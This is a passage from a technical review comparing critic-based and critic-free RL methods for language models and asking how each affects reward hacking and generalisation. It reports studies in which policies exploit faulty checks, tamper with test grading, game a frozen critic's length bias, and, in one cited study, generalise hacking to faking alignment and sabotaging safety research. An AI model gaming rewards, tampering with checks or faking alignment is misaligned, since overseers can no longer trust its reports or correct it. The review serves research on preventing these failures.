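$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{p_H}{p_G} = (1-p)(p_H - p_G)$$

so whichever accepted answer is already more common pulls further ahead. If the policy gives the wrong one 30% of the time and the correct one 20%, both become more likely at first, but the wrong one grows faster. As acceptance approaches 100%, any further gain for the wrong answer has to come from the correct one. In a real model, answers share parameters, so an update that favours correct answers over rejected ones can also favour accepted errors over correct answers.

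Moya and colleagues also prove that no method using only the training record can guarantee that the check accepts fewer errors without also reducing correct answers. This is because two different definitions of correctness can fit the same check and produce identical records. A critic trained on the check's rewards learns only from that record, so the limit applies to it too.

In their language-model experiment, they used GRPO to train a half-billion-parameter model against a check that examined only part of each answer. The share of answers that passed the check rose from 69.5% to 99.4%, while the share that were correct fell from 30.5% to 2.2%. They did not train a version with a critic, but their theory predicts this result without assuming a group baseline or a noisy gradient.

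Li, Woo and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Reward Hacking*, reach a similar conclusion about adding rewards together. Suppose a policy can answer briefly or carefully, and earns one point for brevity and one for correctness. Brief answers always earn the brevity point and are correct 10% of the time. Careful answers are correct 91% of the time and brief 10% of the time. Brief answers then average 1.10 points and careful ones 1.01, so the combined reward favors brief answers, though most are wrong.

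In an analysis of average updates, GRPO, Dr. GRPO and the exact policy gradient all end with the policy answering briefly, even if it starts out nine times as likely to answer carefully. A critic would not change which behaviour gets more reward, but if it reduced noise, training could find the small difference sooner.

### How the critic could still matter

One reason hacking rates might differ is that the methods learn at different speeds. A less noisy method reaches any high-reward behaviour, including a hack, in fewer steps. Two methods can therefore have different hacking rates after 200 steps but the same rate once they reach the same reward.

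Better credit assignment could speed up hacking in the same way. If starting a shortcut raises the chance of a reward from 0.1 to 0.9, a perfect critic with λ = 0 reinforces that step every time, just as it reinforced the good first step in the two-step task. GRPO's advantage is noisier and applies to the whole answer, so a short run may also reinforce harmless habits that happened to accompany the hack.

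GRPO's division by the standard deviation could matter more, because it changes the weight of each prompt. Compared with Dr. GRPO, it gives a prompt with one success in eight attempts about 1.5 times as much weight relative to a prompt with four successes in eight. If honest solutions are rare on hard prompts, the single success may well be a hack.

Wu and Tang (2026), in *From Rebound to Remedy*, show how much the supply of honest successes can matter. They used GRPO to train two small models on programming problems in an environment that let the models tamper with the grading. The models first tried to tamper and failed, then tried to solve the problems, and finally went back to tampering and found a method that worked. Both models followed this pattern with all five random seeds.

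One of the two models kept solving easier problems honestly. Limiting how many correct answers could contribute to each update made both models return to tampering sooner. Wu and Tang did not repeat the runs without dividing by the standard deviation, so the effect of giving hard prompts extra weight is unknown.

A noisy baseline can also give an advantage the wrong sign, so that an update makes a bad answer more likely. Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, assume that wrong signs cause much of reward hacking. However, they are concerned with errors in the reward model. Working with Dr. GRPO, they calculate how far the reward model's final layer would have to change to reverse each answer's sign:

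$$\Delta_i = \frac{|\hat{A}_i|}{\lVert h_i - \bar h \rVert}$$

Here $h_i$ is the reward model's internal representation of answer $i$, and $\bar h$ is the group's average. The method reduces the influence of answers with a small $\Delta_i$. It beat ordinary Dr. GRPO and several other defences in most of the tests. This supports making training less sensitive to reward-model errors, but it is weak evidence about critics. Wrong signs caused by a noisy baseline average out over many rollouts, whereas a reward model that overrates a certain kind of answer pushes the policy in the wrong direction every time.

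The remaining possibility is that the policy exploits the critic itself. Suppose a confident phrase raises the critic's prediction from 0.4 to 0.7 without changing the real chance of success. With λ = 0, the phrase gets an advantage of +0.3, but with λ = 1, the critic's error adds only noise. PPO also keeps refitting the critic, so as the phrase becomes common, the critic should learn that it does not lead to more reward. The policy can exploit the error only until then.

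A value function can also help prevent hacking if it contains information that the reward lacks. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) lowers the estimated value of tokens outside the range of familiar responses, where the reward model is less reliable. In its tests, the reward model's score and a separate measure of quality both kept rising. An ordinary critic doesn't add this information because it learns only to predict the reward.

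### Over-optimisation with and without a critic

The best-known measurements of reward hacking come from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). It used a "gold" reward model in place of human judgement and trained smaller proxy models on the gold model's preferences. It then compared PPO with best-of-$n$ sampling, which generates $n$ answers and keeps the one the proxy scores highest. Write $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. These curves fitted the gold reward:

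$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta\log d)$$

The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ differ between the two methods. Both curves rise and then fall, with peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ for best-of-$n$ and $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$ for reinforcement learning. Best-of-$n$ has no critic and doesn't update the policy, so over-optimisation does not require a critic. Reinforcement learning improved and over-optimised more slowly than best-of-$n$ as KL divergence increased. The relationship between proxy and gold scores was similar for the two methods.

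Removing the separate reward model doesn't prevent the problem either. According to *RePO* (2025), Rafailov and colleagues extended these curves to methods like DPO in 2024. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) compared DPO and PPO on summaries, using a one-billion-parameter model and a gold reward. With longer training, PPO levelled off but DPO got worse, so its main runs stopped at 100,000 samples. Retraining the reward model partway through led to significant further gains. PPO and DPO also train on different data, so the contrast can't be attributed to the critic.

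In an earlier test of writing positive film reviews, Rafailov and colleagues found that DPO earned more true reward than PPO at every KL divergence, even when PPO trained on the true reward. PPO could not have hacked the true reward, so the gap in that case must come from how well each method optimised.

### Trials that share a reward

No published trial seems to compare reward hacking under PPO, GRPO, RLOO and DPO with everything else equal. Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) came closest in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*. They trained four models on the same helpfulness preferences, with one reward model for each starting model. Besides PPO, GRPO and DPO, they tested A2C, a critic-based method without clipping.

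In this table, "hacking" means the reward model's score rose without a matching gain in the win rate judged by GPT-5-nano. "Collapse" means the score and the win rate both fell sharply.

| Starting model | PPO | A2C | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | Hacking | Hacking, then collapse | Mild hacking late in training |
| Gemma 2 9B | Hacking, then collapse | Hacking, then collapse | Mild hacking late in training |
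| Llama 3.1 8B | Hacking, then collapse | Neither clearly | Sustained hacking |
| Qwen3 4B | Neither | Neither | Neither |

The critic-based methods look worse overall, but training settings differed between methods. With Gemma 2 2B, PPO trained on about 21,500 prompts and began reward hacking after roughly 10,000, while GRPO's training ended after about 8,600. GRPO's policy learning rate was also 3 to 20 times PPO's on every model except Gemma 2 9B.

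Gemma 2 9B therefore gives the fairest comparison, since the learning rates and the number of prompts matched. PPO's win rate fell to zero, while GRPO's declined only mildly. But PPO used λ = 0.95, so its updates relied heavily on the critic, and GRPO sampled five answers per prompt. PPO's win rate reached zero only after its reward had collapsed, which is a failure of optimisation, since a successful hack would have kept the reward high. This fits Fu and colleagues' view that large rewards made the critic unstable.

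Reward hacking under GRPO was clearest on Llama 3.1 8B, where the win rate fell from about 68% to 52% as the reward model's score kept rising. DPO ended with a win rate of about 74% on that model. On Qwen3 4B, GRPO ended at about 84% and DPO at about 77%, so neither method was consistently better.

*Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared three critic-free methods on questions about images. The deliberately extreme reward gave +5 for one stock refusal, +1 for similar wording and −1 for almost anything else.

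| Hacking rate | 2B model | 4B model | 8B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 48–53% at every size | 48–53% at every size | 48–53% at every size |
| RLOO | 67–68% at every size | 67–68% at every size | 67–68% at every size |
| DAPO | 67.2% | 48.5% | 45.5% |

None of these methods has a critic, so a critic can't explain the gap of 14 to 20 points in hacking rate between GRPO and RLOO. Yao and colleagues suggest that GRPO's division by the standard deviation reduced the effect of the extreme reward. RLOO also reached high rewards fastest, so part of its higher hacking rate may come from faster learning.

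The KL penalty may also explain some of the difference. RLOO subtracted the penalty from the reward, while GRPO kept it as a separate term and divided only the reward term by the group's standard deviation. In a group of eight with a mix of +5 and −1 rewards, the standard deviation is between 2 and 3, so the same KL coefficient was two to three times as strong relative to the reward in GRPO. Yao and colleagues' advice to avoid RLOO when a reward is exploitable needs to be tested with matched penalties.

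With less extreme rewards, different critic-free methods have produced the same pattern. *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (2025) trained models on tasks with a loophole, mainly with RLOO. Its measure of shortcut use rose as hacking began, and the same happened with GRPO. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) studied how training on some prompts affects hacking on others. With both exact gradients and sampled GRPO, training suppressed hacks or made them more common, depending on the conditions.

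### Does a critic discourage repetitive text?

*Open-Reasoner-Zero* reports that its critic assigned lower values to repetitive text, and treats this as an advantage over GRPO. A critic trained to predict whether answers are correct should do this, because a solution stuck in a loop rarely reaches the right answer. But the critic predicts whatever reward is used in training, so if a reward model favoured repetition, an accurate critic would assign higher values to repetitive text.

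The effect on the policy also depends on λ. Suppose the chance of success is 0.5 before a loop and 0.05 inside it, and the answer fails.

| Source of the advantage | Token that starts the loop | Later tokens in the loop |
|---|---|---|
| Group mean of 0.5 | −0.50 | −0.50 |
| Critic, λ = 1 | −0.50 | −0.05 |
| Critic, λ = 0 | −0.45 | About 0 |

With λ = 1, as in *Open-Reasoner-Zero*, the low prediction reduces the penalty on later tokens in the loop. This is sensible credit assignment, since earlier tokens already caused most of the expected loss in reward. Averaged over many rollouts, the critic and the group mean give the same update. The critic can make avoiding loops easier to learn, but it doesn't add a penalty for repetition.

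A critic does not reliably prevent repetition in practice either. SP³O also trains with a critic, and its outputs were often repetitive until its developers changed how they trained the critic.

### Using a frozen critic as the reward

*Unlocking the Critic* trained a four-billion-parameter policy directly against the predictions of a frozen critic. A PPO run had first trained the critic on about 563,000 mathematics rollouts with checked answers. The critic's prediction at the end of each answer then served as the policy's reward. This second stage used no KL penalty and did not check the answers.

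When two answers to the same problem were both right or both wrong, the critic tended to score the longer one lower, a flaw the policy could exploit. In an early run with the raw score as the reward, answers became 73% shorter within 100 steps. The gap between the average score and the true success rate grew from 0.19 to 0.70, while validation accuracy fell by 17 points.

Later runs subtracted a correction for length from the score. Some also converted the corrected score to pass or fail, so that raising it further above the threshold earned no extra reward. The policy scored 21.2% on AIME 2026 before these runs.

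| Reward | Source of the advantage | Highest AIME score | Final AIME score | Change in answer length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critic's score, no correction | Frozen critic | 23.8% | 17.1% | −35% |
| Critic's score, partial correction | Frozen critic | 25.4% | 19.6% | +13% |
| Critic's score, full correction | Frozen critic | 29.2% | 16.2% | +34% |
| Critic's score, full correction | Group comparison | 28.3% | 15.8% | +33% |
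| Pass or fail, average of three runs | Frozen critic | 25.7% | 21.2% | Within 13% |
| Actual answer check | Ordinary critic | 25.0% | 21.7% | Little change |

The full correction turned a bias towards short answers into a drift towards long ones. By the end of that run, the model restated its answer an average of 68 times per response, up from about twice at the start. The 29.2% peak suggests that the critic contained useful information, but the policy later lost all that gain.

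The two rows with the full correction give the most closely matched comparison of hacking with and without a critic's advantages. Both runs used the same flawed reward, data and starting policy, and both eventually failed. Over 90% of answers hit the length limit from step 150 with group comparisons, and from step 231 with the critic's baseline. Dividing by the group's standard deviation may have made the group-comparison run fail sooner by magnifying the length correction. The comparison is only weak evidence about timing because each method was run once. It also used a frozen critic, whereas PPO would keep training the critic.

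Converting the score to pass or fail prevented the collapse but not all exploitation. At first, the critic's pass rate was about one percentage point higher than the share of answers that were correct. By step 300, the gap had grown to about five points. When the actual answer check scored a random half of the rollouts, the gap ended at 1.3 points.

These runs show that a policy can quickly find flaws in a critic that looks accurate, but not that this happens in ordinary PPO, where the reward doesn't come from the critic and training keeps refitting the critic. The risk is greatest when λ is well below 1 and answers are long. A related case may be Yuan and colleagues' early PPO runs, in which a badly initialised critic led to much shorter answers. Accuracy also fell in those runs, so the policy was following the critic's errors without hacking the actual reward.

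### Reward quality and the KL penalty

Changing the reward has usually had a much larger effect than changing the estimator. Each row below compares two versions of the same experiment, but the rows use different tasks and measures.

| Change | Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLOO to GRPO (Yao and colleagues) | Hacking rate | 67–68% | 48–53% |
| Reward also compares answers with a reference, 2B model (Yao and colleagues) | Hacking rate | 42.6% | 25.5% |
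| Critic baseline to group comparison (*Unlocking the Critic*) | Final AIME score | 16.2% | 15.8% |
| Brevity earns credit only if the answer is correct (Li, Woo and colleagues) | Pass@4 | 22.0% | 58.1% |
| Correctness audits on a quarter of accepted answers (Moya and colleagues) | Correct answers | 2.2% | 95.2% |
| Bounded reward in PPO (Fu and colleagues) | Win rate against the starting model | 0.1% | 70.8% |

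The first two rows show similar changes, but the comparison of RLOO with GRPO used the extreme reward and had the KL confound. The bounded reward in the last row compares each answer's score with that of a reference answer and converts the difference to a number between 0 and 1. It prevented an almost total failure, even though training used the same reward model and kept PPO's critic.

Adding information to a reward reduces hacking only if the information is reliable. When Yao and colleagues added a simple keyword check for whether answers mentioned what was in the image, the hacking rate rose by 2 to 3 points at every model size. When a stronger model checked whether the image supported each answer to questions about charts, the rate fell from 10.0% to 8.5%.

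Evidence on the KL penalty is mixed. In Fu and colleagues' PPO runs, raising the penalty's coefficient from 0.01 to 0.1 lowered the reward model's score but improved the win rate. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* found that the penalty did not measurably improve the gold reward at a given KL divergence. A penalty can therefore protect a run by keeping the policy close to its starting point, without making the reward harder to exploit.

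That protection can also block useful learning. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026), a four-billion-parameter model trained with GRPO on programming problems reached a hacking rate of 49.8%. A stronger KL penalty suppressed the hacking, but accuracy stayed within three points of its level before training. In one of *Wrong the Same Way*'s experiments, training without a penalty reduced hacks. Adding a penalty eliminated that reduction and lowered accuracy from 97.8% to 82.1%, because it pulled the policy back towards the starting model's mix of correct answers and hacks.

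## Whether dropping the critic changes how behaviour generalises

Training also changes how a model handles prompts it wasn't trained on. Its scores on new problems may rise or fall, it may become unable to solve problems it could once solve with enough attempts, and a habit such as cheating may spread to unrelated situations. Researchers have compared training with and without a critic on the first two effects, but apparently not on the spread of habits.

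### Scores on new problems

Learning the training problems faster can lower scores on new ones. In Qi and colleagues' small test, each run generated about 1.5 million answers to 1,460 mathematics problems, or roughly a thousand per problem. They used AIME 2025 to check whether the policy was still improving on other problems.

| Critic-based set-up | Reward on training problems | AIME 2025 accuracy |
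|---|---|---|
| λ = 0.99 | Rises fast | Peaks early, then clearly declines |
| λ = 0.99, critic shown the reference answer | Rises faster still | Rises sooner, peaks earlier |
| λ adapted to length, α = 0.4 | Rises more slowly than with λ = 0.99 | Declines less |
| λ = 1 | Rises slowest | Avoids the decline |

A policy can raise its reward on a fixed set of problems by learning habits that carry over to other problems, such as checking its arithmetic, or by memorising answers, which doesn't carry over. Once it solves nearly every training problem, memorising may be most of what it has left to learn. Every run lasted 1,500 rounds, so a faster method reaches that point sooner and trains for longer afterwards. Qi and colleagues compared the runs at equal numbers of rounds, so a low λ may simply overfit sooner. A comparison at equal training reward would show whether it also transfers worse.

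Giving the critic the reference answer may make memorising easier. If the answer is 204, the critic can raise its prediction as soon as the policy writes "204", whatever reasoning came before, and bootstrapping then gives those tokens credit.

The size of the updates matters too. AIME scores improved when Qi and colleagues stopped normalising advantages, presumably because the updates could then shrink once the policy had little left to learn. GRPO may also keep updates too large at that stage, because dividing by the standard deviation enlarges the advantages of rare failures, but the small test had no critic-free run for comparison.

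With about 40,000 training problems, overfitting was less of a concern, and showing the critic the reference answer improved AIME scores. Qi and colleagues also trained Qwen3-30B-A3B and its base version on about 17,000 problems. Their recipe scored higher than Dr. GRPO on Qwen3-30B-A3B and about the same on the base version. When they trained Qwen3-30B-A3B using a critic without the recipe's limit on predictions, and with normalised advantages, AIME scores did not improve after the first 100 steps.

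Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared six algorithms by using each to train Qwen2.5-7B on 2,000 competition problems. They used the same software throughout and sampled eight answers to each of 128 prompts per batch. They then tested the models on 821 other problems from the same collection and on MATH500, a separate set. The table shows accuracy with one attempt per problem.

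| Method | Training problems | New problems | MATH500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 9.9% | 10.2% | 34.5% |
| PPO | 27.2% | 26.8% | 75.2% |
| GRPO, step 150 | 26.1% | 25.1% | 74.4% |
| RLOO | 28.6% | 28.1% | 75.0% |
| REINFORCE++ | 28.2% | 28.0% | 75.4% |
| ReMax | 24.4% | 23.8% | 73.5% |
| DAPO | 31.4% | 26.5% | 75.6% |
| GRPO, step 300 | 33.6% | 27.1% | 75.4% |
| GRPO, step 450 | 42.5% | 28.3% | 76.3% |

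PPO, the only method here with a critic, scored 1.7 points higher than GRPO and 1.3 points lower than RLOO on new problems. Yue and colleagues suspect that ReMax did worst because its baseline, the reward of a single greedy answer, can only be 0 or 1.

DAPO fitted the training problems best at first but scored almost five points lower on new ones. It also needed three to six times as many samples per batch. GRPO had similar scores on both sets by step 300, so DAPO may just have reached the same point sooner. How long a model trains seems to affect overfitting more than how the method computes advantages.

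The large gains on MATH500 may not reflect much new reasoning. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) found that short training runs mainly improve how a model formats its answers.

The bias trial by Reddy and colleagues is little help in judging whether critics affect transfer, because PPO's critic had barely learned anything. The first results might suggest that GRPO transfers better than PPO, but when they repeated the trial on Llama 3.2 3B, GRPO did worst on BBQ, a test in which the right response is that the question can't be answered. GRPO lowered accuracy from 48.7% to 47.2%, while PPO left it almost unchanged. BBQ was also a poor test of transfer, because the reward model had been trained partly on BBQ sentences.

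### Solutions found with many attempts

A model's average accuracy can rise while the set of problems it can solve shrinks. Suppose it solves one problem 50% of the time and a harder one 2% of the time. If training changes these rates to 95% and 0.1%, average accuracy rises from 26% to 48%, but the chance of solving the harder problem at least once in 256 attempts falls from 99% to 23%.

When a model trains on an easier and a harder problem together, the harder one rarely produces a success to learn from, so most of the useful signal comes from the easier one. Those updates can make solutions to the harder problem less likely, because both problems depend on the same parameters. A critic can't supply the missing successes.

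Yue and colleagues found that reinforcement learning improved first-attempt accuracy in mathematics, programming and questions about images, but the starting models caught up and then did better when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. On the Minerva mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter starting model led its trained version by about nine points at 128 attempts. Lucky guesses don't seem to explain the starting models' advantage. Yue and colleagues read the starting model's solutions to the 25 hardest GSM8K problems it had solved, and found at least one valid solution for 24 of them.

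Most of those comparisons used models trained with GRPO or a variant, so they can't show whether a critic would have helped. The trial of six algorithms is more useful. This table shows the share of problems solved within 256 attempts.

| Method | Training problems | New problems |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 67.2% | 69.1% |
| PPO | 65.8% | 69.2% |
| GRPO, step 150 | 66.3% | 68.3% |
| RLOO | 66.4% | 69.2% |
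| REINFORCE++ | 67.7% | 69.7% |
| ReMax | 65.5% | 67.5% |
| DAPO | 66.1% | 67.0% |
| GRPO, step 300 | 65.3% | 66.6% |
| GRPO, step 450 | 64.3% | 63.9% |

PPO solved about seven more of the 821 new problems than GRPO, but RLOO, which has no critic, did just as well as PPO. On the training problems, PPO solved slightly fewer than GRPO. Training GRPO from step 150 to step 450 lowered its score on new problems by 4.4 points, more than the 2.7-point gap between the best and worst of the six algorithms.

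Adding a small KL penalty to GRPO left first-attempt accuracy about the same but greatly reduced the share of problems solved within 128 attempts. Sampling 32 answers per prompt instead of eight raised that share, but Yue and colleagues stopped the run after 220 steps, before first-attempt accuracy had levelled off, so less training may explain some of the benefit. When they made a trained model's outputs as random as the starting model's, they recovered only part of the lost range. *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025) found that rewarding randomness during PPO training encouraged exploration without necessarily improving performance.

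*The Reasoning Boundary Paradox* (2025) argues that reinforcement learning constrains language models, but ProRL (Liu, Diao and colleagues, 2025) argues that prolonged training expands what they can solve. ProRL used a modified version of GRPO, which has no critic, so leaving out the critic doesn't by itself prevent such gains.

*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* supports parts of both views. It examined 29 school mathematics problems that a 1.5-billion-parameter model got wrong before reinforcement learning and right afterwards. The original model solved all 29 within 64 attempts, so training had mainly made existing solutions more likely. Longer training also modestly improved reasoning.

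Bai and colleagues measured performance over repeated attempts with and without a critic, but only up to 16 attempts per problem. LiSAO used a critic throughout, while Li²SAO started with group comparisons and switched to a critic partway through. The scores were taken at step 500 and averaged over three years of AIME problems.

| Method | Mathematics, 1 attempt | Mathematics, 16 attempts | Tools, 1 attempt | Tools, 16 attempts |
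|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 18.8% | 48.9% | 15.4% | 58.9% |
| GRPO | 63.6% | 83.3% | 61.8% | 85.6% |
| LiSAO | 61.9% | 84.4% | 63.2% | 87.8% |
| Li²SAO | 67.0% | 86.7% | 64.6% | 90.0% |

In mathematics, GRPO led LiSAO by 1.7 points with one attempt but trailed by 1.1 points with 16 attempts. Averaged over five checkpoints, GRPO's lead shrank from 6.7 to 1.5 points as the number of attempts rose from one to 16. With tools, LiSAO's final lead grew from 1.4 to 2.2 points.

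LiSAO's leads at 16 attempts might mean that training with a critic preserves more solutions, but the evidence is weak. The three AIME sets contain 90 problems in all, so the leads amount to one problem in mathematics and two with tools. LiSAO also masked off-policy tokens and trained on a wider variety of prompts per batch, which could preserve more solutions even without a critic.

All three methods solved far more problems within 16 attempts than the starting models did. This is consistent with the results of Yue and colleagues, whose starting models often needed many more attempts to catch up. Some of the gain in mathematics may also have come from recovering existing skills, because those runs began from a model that had already been post-trained, with its long-reasoning mode switched off.

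### Training on the policy's own answers

PPO and GRPO both train on the policy's own answers, unlike ordinary DPO and supervised fine-tuning. This may affect generalisation more than whether training uses a critic.

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) tested how GRPO affects forgetting, the loss of old skills as a model learns a new task. They trained a three-billion-parameter model on mathematics, science questions or tool use, then tested it on six unrelated benchmarks. GRPO left the old skills nearly intact, while supervised fine-tuning lost some of those skills in reaching similar scores on the new task.

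They then compared four methods on the science questions, to separate the source of the answers from the use of wrong answers.

| Source of answers | Correct answers only | Correct and wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| The policy | REINFORCE with rewards of 1 and 0: less forgetting | GRPO: less forgetting |
| Stored data | Supervised fine-tuning: more forgetting | SimPO, a relative of DPO: more forgetting |

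Lai and colleagues (2025) attributed reinforcement learning's advantage to its use of wrong answers. These results are evidence against that explanation, though they come from one task and one small model.

The top row also provides indirect evidence about critics. This version of REINFORCE has no baseline and GRPO has one, but they forgot similar amounts. When λ = 1, PPO doesn't bootstrap and its critic serves only as a baseline, so it should behave similarly, but Shenfeld and colleagues didn't test it.

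Training on stored answers doesn't always cause more forgetting. When Shenfeld and colleagues fine-tuned a model on answers from one already trained by reinforcement learning, it learned and forgot roughly as much as the model that supplied the answers. The KL divergence between the original and trained models on the new task, a measure of how far training had moved the model, predicted forgetting. A curve based on this divergence explained 96% of the variation in forgetting in a small image-recognition experiment and 71% in language models.

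Shenfeld and colleagues also prove that, in an idealised setting, policy-gradient training ends at the fully correct policy closest to the starting one. In their proof, training alternates between keeping only correct samples and refitting the policy to them, which preserves the proportions of the correct answers if the policy can fit them exactly. Ordinary gradient steps need not preserve those proportions. Suppose a policy gives one correct answer 30% of the time, another 10% and a wrong answer 60%. The closest fully correct policy gives the two correct answers 75% and 25% of the time. But if each answer has its own adjustable score, as in Moya and colleagues' analysis of faulty checks, exact gradient ascent reaches 99% accuracy with the two correct answers at about 95% and 4%. Training on its own answers can therefore keep a policy fairly close to where it started and still narrow the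 range of its solutions. A critic would not prevent this, because the calculation already assumes noise-free updates.

Training a model only on its own answers can also limit what it discovers. Yue and colleagues tested a seven-billion-parameter model trained on solutions written by DeepSeek-R1. Unlike the version trained by reinforcement learning, it solved more problems than its starting model at every number of attempts they tried. Stored answers can therefore teach a model solutions it would rarely find on its own, although they may cause more forgetting.

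Training a policy on its own samples doesn't always improve it. Reddy and colleagues also tried online DPO, which compares pairs of the policy's own answers, and it hardly changed the model's scores on any benchmark. GRPO did better with groups of four than with pairs, and better still with groups of eight. Larger groups also provide more answers to learn from, so the improvement may not come from group comparison itself.

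A critic might still affect forgetting by allowing training on one rollout per prompt, which keeps the data more up to date in asynchronous systems. However, Shenfeld and colleagues did not study training on slightly outdated rollouts.

### When cheating spreads to other tasks

In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic gave a pretrained model information about reward hacking, through synthetic documents or prompts, then trained it in coding environments from Anthropic's production systems. The model learned to cheat on the coding tasks, and this generalised to other kinds of misbehaviour. In separate tests, it pretended to share its developers' aims in 50% of responses and sabotaged safety research in 12% of cases, though nobody had trained it to do either.

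*(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (Golechha, Black and Bloom, 2026) is an open replication from the UK AI Security Institute, with public code, data and model checkpoints.

Neither team aimed to compare ways of computing advantages. No published study seems to have trained otherwise identical models with and without a critic and measured how far cheating spread.

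Dropping the critic may have only a small effect on how behaviour generalises. MacDiarmid and colleagues changed the instructions during training so that the model no longer associated cheating on a task with broader misbehaviour. The model cheated just as often but misbehaved less elsewhere, so its misbehaviour elsewhere depended on what it associated with cheating and not only on how often it cheated. PPO with λ = 1 and group methods also reward the same behaviour on average.

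Researchers could use the public code to test this by training two models on the same rewards, one with a critic and one with group comparisons. They would need to compare the models at the same rate of cheating, because one method may discover the hacks sooner.
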